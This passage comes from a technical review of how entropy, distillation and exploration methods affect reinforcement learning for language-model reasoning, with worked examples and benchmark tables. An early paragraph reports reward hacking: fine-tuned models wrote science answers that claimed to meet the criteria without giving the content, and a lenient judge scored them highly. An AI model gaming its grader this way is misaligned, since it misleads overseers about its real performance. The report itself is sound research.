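For Qwen2.5-3B, the model whose entropy Wang and colleagues plotted, distillation also left more entropy than supervised fine-tuning did. To test whether this explained the gain, they raised the teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 1.2 and its top-p threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 when generating answers for supervised fine-tuning. The student's entropy rose, but after 200 steps of reinforcement learning its training reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 under the original sampling settings and 0.776 for a distilled model.

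This is one of the few experiments that raised a model's entropy without changing the training method, and the extra entropy brought no visible benefit. The test was short, though, and the student still had less entropy than the distilled model. A larger increase or a longer run might have given a different result.

Distillation may also have worked better than supervised fine-tuning as a warm start for a reason other than its higher entropy. On science questions, models that began with supervised fine-tuning increasingly produced answers that said they met the criteria without giving the required content, and the judge often accepted these statements. After 600 steps, a search for phrases typical of such answers flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned models' answers, compared with 1.7% for distilled models. When the judge rescored the flagged answers under stricter instructions, the average score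 of the fine-tuned model fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

### Reducing entropy on purpose

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, added a penalty on token entropy to the usual supervised fine-tuning loss and report consistently higher accuracy on maths and programming. This suggests that high entropy is not always useful. A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows how lowering entropy can raise accuracy.

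Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong answer, but the training data contains only the first correct answer. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Correct answer in the data | Other correct answer | Wrong answer | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.90 |

The usual loss depends only on the probability of the answer in the data, so it prefers the second policy, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If we add entropy to the loss with a weight $\lambda$, the total is

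$$-\log \pi(\text{answer in the data}) + \lambda H$$

The first policy has the lower total when $\lambda$ is above about 1.08. The penalty helps here because the second policy's extra entropy comes from a wrong answer. With other probabilities, the same penalty could remove the second correct answer instead. Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that a related penalty leads to correct answers as the amount of data grows, assuming there are only finitely many different sets of answers that the possible policies rule out.

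Agarwal and colleagues (2025) improved results in maths, physics and programming by minimizing token entropy on a model's own answers, without using any correct solutions. This kind of training makes the model's preferred answers more likely. Suppose it squares the probabilities of two possible answers and rescales them to sum to 1. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 60%, its probability rises to 69%, but if it starts at 30%, it falls to 16%. Accuracy improves if the model's preferences are right often enough.

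Petrenko and colleagues also attribute such results to sharpening a policy that already gives higher probability to high-reward answers, and note that sharpening can lower pass@k. These experiments show that single-answer accuracy can improve because entropy falls. They don't show whether low entropy would hold back later reinforcement learning.

### Varied answers that ignore the prompt

Entropy measures how much a model varies its text for a given prompt, but not whether the text relates to that prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied agents that write out their reasoning before each action. They found that an agent's reasoning can stay varied while drifting towards stock passages that it uses for every prompt, a failure they call *template collapse*.

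Let $X$ be the prompt, including everything the agent has seen so far, and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. The total variety of reasoning across prompts splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The *conditional entropy* $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety of the model's reasoning within one prompt, which entropy measurements in training are meant to capture. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. It is zero if the model uses the same mixture of texts for every prompt.

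Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and the model chooses with equal probability among the passages available for each. In nats:

| Passages the model uses | Within-prompt variety, $H(Z \mid X)$ | Dependence on prompt, $I(X;Z)$ | Total variety, $H(Z)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two suited to each prompt | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| One suited to each prompt | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The same two for both prompts | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
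| The same four for both prompts | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The model with four stock passages has the highest within-prompt entropy, although its reasoning contains no information about the prompt. The model with one suitable passage for each prompt has zero within-prompt entropy but may solve both prompts.

Researchers can't calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a batch of answers. They compute the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch and check whether it is highest under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the prompt would pass this check only 1.6% of the time. A more detailed version measures how much more likely the reasoning is under its own prompt than on average across all the prompts.

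They attribute template collapse to prompts on which all attempts get similar rewards. On these prompts, as in groups where every reward is the same, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate the update, and neither depends on which reasoning suits the prompt. An entropy bonus can therefore keep the text varied while the reasoning becomes less specific to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and rules for filtering prompts. Task success correlated moderately with their best estimate of mutual information (rank correlation +0.39) and weakly and negatively with entropy (−0.11 to −0.14). They conclude from the negative sign that entropy is misleading, but correlations this close to zero mostly suggest that entropy predicted little about task success.

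Directly changing the entropy bonus and KL penalty affected entropy more than mutual information and rarely led to clearly better performance. Pushing entropy too high made training unstable.

Another experiment changed the training prompts for an agent solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. At each step, the researchers ranked the prompts by how much rewards varied between attempts, and they trained each run on only one quarter of them.

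| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual information estimate | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Training on the lowest quarter left more entropy than training on the second quarter, but the agent succeeded only about half as often. This supports the idea that differences in reward matter, but doesn't show that higher mutual information caused the better results. In a related test, the researchers kept every prompt but trained on only the best and worst attempts. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, although the mutual information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Mutual information can reveal templates that entropy misses, but like entropy, it isn't a reliable measure of the model's overall performance.

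### Collapse and overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives a 70% probability, about 70% should be correct. Training on a right-or-wrong reward can destroy calibration.

Suppose that on a set of problems the model can't tell apart, one answer is right 70% of the time and another is right 30% of the time. If the model chooses the first answer with probability $q$, its average reward is

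$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

At $q = 0.7$, the policy is calibrated and its average reward is 0.58. At $q = 1$, its average reward is 0.70. Training therefore pushes the policy to give the first answer every time, even though that answer is wrong in 30% of cases. Accuracy rises while entropy falls to zero and the model becomes overconfident.

In Jin and colleagues' comparison, GRPO raised the log-probability of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them, which fits this account. But the gap can also narrow because all the values approach zero. If average log-probabilities of −0.2 for correct answers and −0.4 for incorrect ones become −0.02 and −0.04, the difference shrinks by a factor of ten, although correct answers still have the higher log-probability.

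Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using ratios. For 12 trained models, they compared token entropy in right and wrong answers to the same questions. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12, and the difference was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models, whose entropy had almost disappeared. Entropy was therefore a less dependable sign of a mistake in those two models, although two models trained with one method can't establish a general rule.

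Keeping entropy high doesn't by itself make a model calibrated. In the two-answer example, an entropy bonus would give the first answer a probability of 70% only if its coefficient were about 0.47. A smaller coefficient would leave the model overconfident, and a larger one underconfident.

### Differences between models and tasks

The choice of model can change both how fast a method loses entropy and how much this matters. Petrenko and colleagues repeated their AppWorld experiment with Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3, LOOP had lost entropy quickly and RLOO had kept more of it. On Qwen2.5, RLOO lost entropy quickly and LOOP did not. The scores on normal tasks, which for Qwen2.5 are the best averages reached during training, were:

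| Starting model | RLOO | LOOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72% | 75% |

With both models, the method that lost entropy faster scored lower, but the gap was 11 points with Qwen3 and only three with Qwen2.5. Before training, Qwen2.5 completed almost 40% of the tasks, while Qwen3 completed less than 10%. A model that rarely succeeds has more to discover, so losing variety early may hurt its score more. However, Petrenko and colleagues attribute Qwen3's poor start to overlong reasoning, so part of what it had to discover may have been how to reason more briefly.

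Limited room for improvement could also explain some of the results against high entropy. Shen notes that other methods had reached 53.2% to 54.7% on the same geometry problems with the same model, so a better warm start may not have been able to raise the score much. Similarly, Jin and colleagues' 19 training variants all ended within 3.5 points of one another on maths, despite very different final entropies.

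Differences between tasks don't explain the reversed order on AIME as well, where higher entropy went with clearly lower scores. They also don't explain the Sokoban results, where the agent had much room to improve but more entropy still didn't reliably help. Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and none varied only entropy on both an easy and a hard task with the same model.

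## Can sampling reach answers that the starting model almost never gives?

Training can reinforce an answer only after the model has written it. If a prompt has a pass rate of one in a million, a group of 16 rollouts contains a right answer 0.0016% of the time, so the first success takes about 62,500 groups on average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had about 333,000 groups across all its problems. Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed, which is still about a million on average.

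Neither sampling temperature nor an entropy bonus indicates which rare answers are worth trying. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%. If a higher temperature doubles the chance of each step, the pass rate rises eightfold and the wait for a correct answer falls to about 7,800 groups. But a higher temperature also produces more stray tokens, which can cancel most of this gain.

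The pass rate can also rise without any success on that prompt, because practice on easier problems changes the same weights. This effect can be harmful too. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the training problems a model solved at least once during GRPO, and compared this with drawing equally many answers from the unchanged starting model. GRPO solved new problems faster at first but had solved fewer in total by the end. On problems it hadn't yet solved, it also produced fewer distinct final answers than the starting model did. Those problems gave no reward signal of their own, so this loss of variety must have come from training on the solved ones.

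### Trained models against their starting models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared pass@k on maths, programming and visual reasoning before and after training. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

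The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Average pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls if training raises the pass rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose the pass rate rises from 30% to 90% on one problem and falls from 2% to 0.05% on another. Average pass@1 across the two problems then rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 56%.

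Changing the algorithm or the amount of sampling did little to close the gap. Six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. Increasing the group from 8 rollouts to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large $k$. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's test temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This helped slightly, so lost entropy explains only part of the gap.

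### Are the extra solutions lucky guesses?

A large $k$ also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 independent random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. This favors the starting model, because its wrong answers are more varied and it therefore makes more distinct guesses.

To check whether rare correct answers came from valid reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On grade-school maths, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the starting model. Both models therefore solved most of these problems validly at least once, but the AIME sample is too small to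 show that the starting model had wider coverage.

Programming provides better evidence because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The starting models overtook the trained ones there too. Formal proofs rule out guessing almost completely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step. GRPO clearly improved results for up to 16 attempts, but at large $k$ the trained model did worse than the starting model on 200 held-out theorems. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain every case in which the starting model overtakes the trained one.

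### Longer training and harder problems

The 2025 paper ProRL claims that its method for unusually long training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Extra steps alone are unlikely to be enough, since pass@256 fell during ordinary training in Yue and colleagues' experiment. ProRL also periodically resets its KL penalty to keep the model exploring. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training could eventually surpass the starting model.

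In another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which changes problem difficulty during training, can take a model beyond its starting point.

*GLM-4.5* describes a two-stage curriculum in which training began with problems of moderate difficulty, then switched to problems with no success in 8 attempts but at least one in 512. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving after the switch, while a run that stayed with moderate problems leveled off. The experiment used a smaller experimental model, not GLM-4.5 itself.

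The second condition limits how many attempts a first success is likely to take. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5% would meet both conditions almost nine times in ten, and with groups of 16 its first success takes about 13 groups on average. A problem with a pass rate of one in a million would almost always be left out, because it has only a 0.05% chance of a success in 512 attempts. The team also used only problems with verified answers in this stage. If the stored answer to a rarely solved problem is wrong, the rare answer that gets a reward is wrong too.

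The experiment shows that a model can keep learning from solutions it rarely finds. It doesn't show that training reached solutions outside the starting model's range, because the selection requires at least one success and the curve measures average accuracy rather than pass@k.

### A few decisive tokens

Training may improve accuracy by changing a small number of token choices within each answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO. They then generated answers by sampling from the starting model as usual, except where the two models had different most likely next tokens. In those places, they used the trained model's choice.

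The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text but raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Each borrowed token also affects everything written after it. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's 6,504.

Some of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same raised pass@1 to 13.2%. But copying the trained model's use of "Wait" with a rule that forced the word after certain formulas lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, so the benefit depended on where the trained model used such words.

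In a larger test, the combined method did better than the trained model over many attempts:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| 4B, trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| 4B, combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| 8B, starting model | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| 8B, trained model | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| 8B, combined | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

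For the 4B models, the combined method's lead over the trained model at $k = 256$ was statistically clear, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the starting model was not. Mixing complete answers from the two models, mostly from the trained one, gave a pass@256 of only 61.5%. The trained model's choices can therefore improve accuracy without losing as much coverage as the trained model does. Zhang and colleagues use the method for diagnosis rather than for practical generation because both models must run at every token.

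They also caution that these results don't prove that training created new lines of reasoning, or that lost variety caused the trained model's lower coverage. Here too, some correct AIME answers may be lucky guesses.

### Training for pass@k

Ordinary training maximizes pass@1, which gives a model no reason to hedge when it is unsure. In the earlier example with one answer that is right 70% of the time and another that is right 30% of the time, it pushes the model to always give the first. If the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, pass@2 is

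$$0.7\,[1-(1-q)^2] + 0.3\,[1-q^2]$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$. Training for pass@2 would therefore preserve both answers in their true proportions.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, give a set of $k$ answers a reward of 1 if at least one of them is right. Instead of generating separate sets, they consider every possible set of $k$ among the $N$ rollouts for a prompt. If $W$ of the rollouts are wrong, the average reward of a set is

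$$\bar R = 1 - \binom{W}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With $\sigma = \sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[1-\bar R-\binom{W-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N-1}{k-1}\right]$$

For 16 rollouts and $k = 4$, these are:

| Right answers | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4, right | Pass@4, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
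| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.73 | −0.12 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |

Pass@4 training puts relatively more weight on hard prompts. It stops updating on a prompt once fewer than four rollouts are wrong, because every set of four then contains a correct answer. This reduces the pressure to make already successful answers even more likely. But all correct answers in a group get the same advantage, even if they are identical. If every rollout is wrong, the update is zero, as in GRPO.

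Chen and colleagues tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@k.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 |
| For pass@1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 |
| For pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| For pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 |

The gains were large for the smaller model and slight for the larger one. Much of the smaller model's final improvement came from code-breaking puzzles, where pass@1 reached 96.9% after two-stage training, compared with 1.2% after ordinary training. The larger, 32B model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training may therefore have helped the smaller model learn puzzles that the larger one could learn without it. Some of the gain from two stages could also come from the extra training.

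Chen and colleagues compared pass@k training to training with entropy bonuses, using coefficients of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. The largest coefficient could make the model collapse. With the smaller ones, the model did worse than with pass@k training and sometimes got worse as training continued. Pass@k training kept entropy relatively high without rewarding it directly.

### Bonuses for rarely seen answers

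A bonus for new final answers can provide a signal even when every rollout is wrong. Song and colleagues adapted the upper confidence bound (UCB), a classic rule that favors actions the learner has rarely tried. If the model has given final answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times during training, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\Big) - b_0$$

The training objective multiplies this bonus by a coefficient and adds it to the advantage. With $b_0 = 0.5$, an answer's bonus is positive until the model has given that answer four times, and negative after that. At 100 times, the bonus is −0.4. Unlike an entropy bonus, this bonus steers the model away from particular mistakes it has repeated.

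Counting is practical because maths questions have few distinct answers. Even with many samples, the starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. Song and colleagues apply the update only to the reasoning before the final number, to stop the model from collecting bonuses just by changing that number. They also drop the bonus if every answer in a group is right.

Without the constant $b_0$, the bonus helped models solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalization. With the constant subtracted, pass@k averaged over three training runs was higher than GRPO's in most settings, for $k$ from 1 to 32. At the end of training, however, it was sometimes about the same as GRPO's for $k$ of 8 or more.

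A policy that favors answers it has rarely given could still try the same new answer in all eight rollouts, then move on to another. Song and colleagues therefore also tested a penalty for repeating answers within a group. On unsolved questions, eight rollouts contained 5.4 distinct answers on average with this penalty, 4.9 with the count-based bonus and 4.8 with GRPO. The penalty did better at large $k$ by the end of training, while the count-based bonus solved more problems during training.

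### Extra reward for unlikely correct answers

To improve pass@k at large $k$, training has to make rare solutions more common. If it raises a pass rate of 1 in 512 by 20%, pass@512 goes from 63% to 70%. Raising a pass rate of 50% by the same proportion leaves pass@512 at practically 100%.

He and colleagues found that GRPO tended to do the opposite. They ranked the correct proofs in each group by their probability under the starting model. Training usually made the likeliest ones more probable but almost never did so for the least likely. Their *unlikeliness reward* is

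$$r_i = R_i\Big(1 - \beta\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. The likeliest answer has rank 0. With their settings of $\beta = 0.25$ and $G = 32$, it gets 0.75 if it is correct, while the least likely gets 0.99. Wrong proofs always get 0, so an incoherent proof gains nothing from being unusual.

The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each method solved in one pass through the data, with 32 attempts per theorem.

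| Method | Theorems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model without training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward also improved pass@k at large $k$, but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Updating twice on each batch helped almost as much. The proposed explanation is that the first update pushes likely proofs past the clipping limit, so the second acts on unlikely ones. In other experiments, repeated updates made entropy fall faster. In the last three runs, He and colleagues also raised the KL penalty from 0.02 to 0.10, which may account for part of the improvement.

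A related approach is to penalize wrong answers without reinforcing right ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites earlier work in which this improved pass@k for all values of $k$, while reinforcing only right answers reduced variety.

### Noise in the prompt

EDEN, a method from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, changes what the model reads before it starts to answer. Inside a language model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding. EDEN appends one extra embedding to the prompt, made by adding random noise to the embedding $e$ of an ordinary token:

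$$\tilde e = e + \rho\,\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is the number of components in the embedding, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\rho$ sets its strength. At $\rho = 0.18$, the noise is about 18% as long as the original embedding. The model then writes its answer with ordinary sampling, so the noise can affect its whole approach without being added again at each token.

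For each group of 16 answers, EDEN has the model write 12 from the normal prompt and four from disturbed versions of it. The disturbed prompts share the same ordinary token, called the anchor, but each has different noise. EDEN keeps the answers to the disturbed prompts that have the largest advantages, positive or negative, and gives them less weight in the update. It trains the model on these answers as if they came from the normal prompt, which makes them off-policy. EDEN does not correct for this with importance weights.

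On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 58.9% | 70.9% |
| GRPO at temperature 1.2 | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| GRPO with a wider upper clipping limit | 59.3% | 71.9% |
| EDEN | 61.3% | 74.0% |

Larger entropy bonuses raised entropy without improving accuracy. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, doubling GRPO's group to 32 rollouts hardly changed the results, while EDEN with 16 raised pass@8 from 66.4% to 69.0%. EDEN needed both its anchor and its noise, because the model did only about as well as with GRPO when it had the anchor alone, and worse when it had the noise alone.

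On the two AIME tests, EDEN raised average pass@256 over GRPO from 51.7% to 58.3% for the 1.5B model and from 63.3% to 70.0% for the 7B model. Each gain is four of 60 problems, some of which could be lucky guesses. Liu and colleagues don't compare EDEN with the starting models at this $k$, so the result doesn't settle whether EDEN solves problems that those models couldn't.

### Comparison with temperature and entropy bonuses

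| Method | Extra cost | Risk to coherence | Advantage over ordinary training at large k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher temperature | Almost none | All unlikely tokens become more probable | No consistent gain at k = 8 |
| Entropy bonus | Memory for the full distribution, or an estimate from samples | The same, and the change stays in the weights | Mixed |
| Pass@k training | Almost none | No direct reward for unusual tokens | Large on a 7B model, small on a 32B model |
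| Bonus for rare final answers | A count of past answers | Can reward new wrong answers | Usually better up to k = 32 |
| Unlikeliness reward | Ranking answers by probability | Low with a strict checker | Better on formal proofs |
| EDEN | Choosing anchors before training | Disturbed answers can fail if sampled too hot too early | Better up to k = 256 on AIME |

The last four methods have better results at large $k$ than temperature or entropy bonuses, but the evidence comes from their developers, who used different tasks and values of $k$. Counting answers works for maths problems with short results, but not for proofs or programs, which can be correct in many forms. The unlikeliness reward needs a checker that reliably rejects bad reasoning, since otherwise it gives extra credit to unusual lucky guesses.

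None of these methods solves the problem of getting a first correct answer. Pass@k training and the unlikeliness reward need at least one correct answer in the group. The count-based bonus and EDEN can change which answers the model tries, but neither uses information about where a solution lies. No experiment here shows either one finding solutions to problems that the starting model solves about once in a million attempts.

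A model can avoid this search by learning from another model's solutions, but the other model must already be able to find them. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and the trained version had clearly higher pass@k throughout the tested range.
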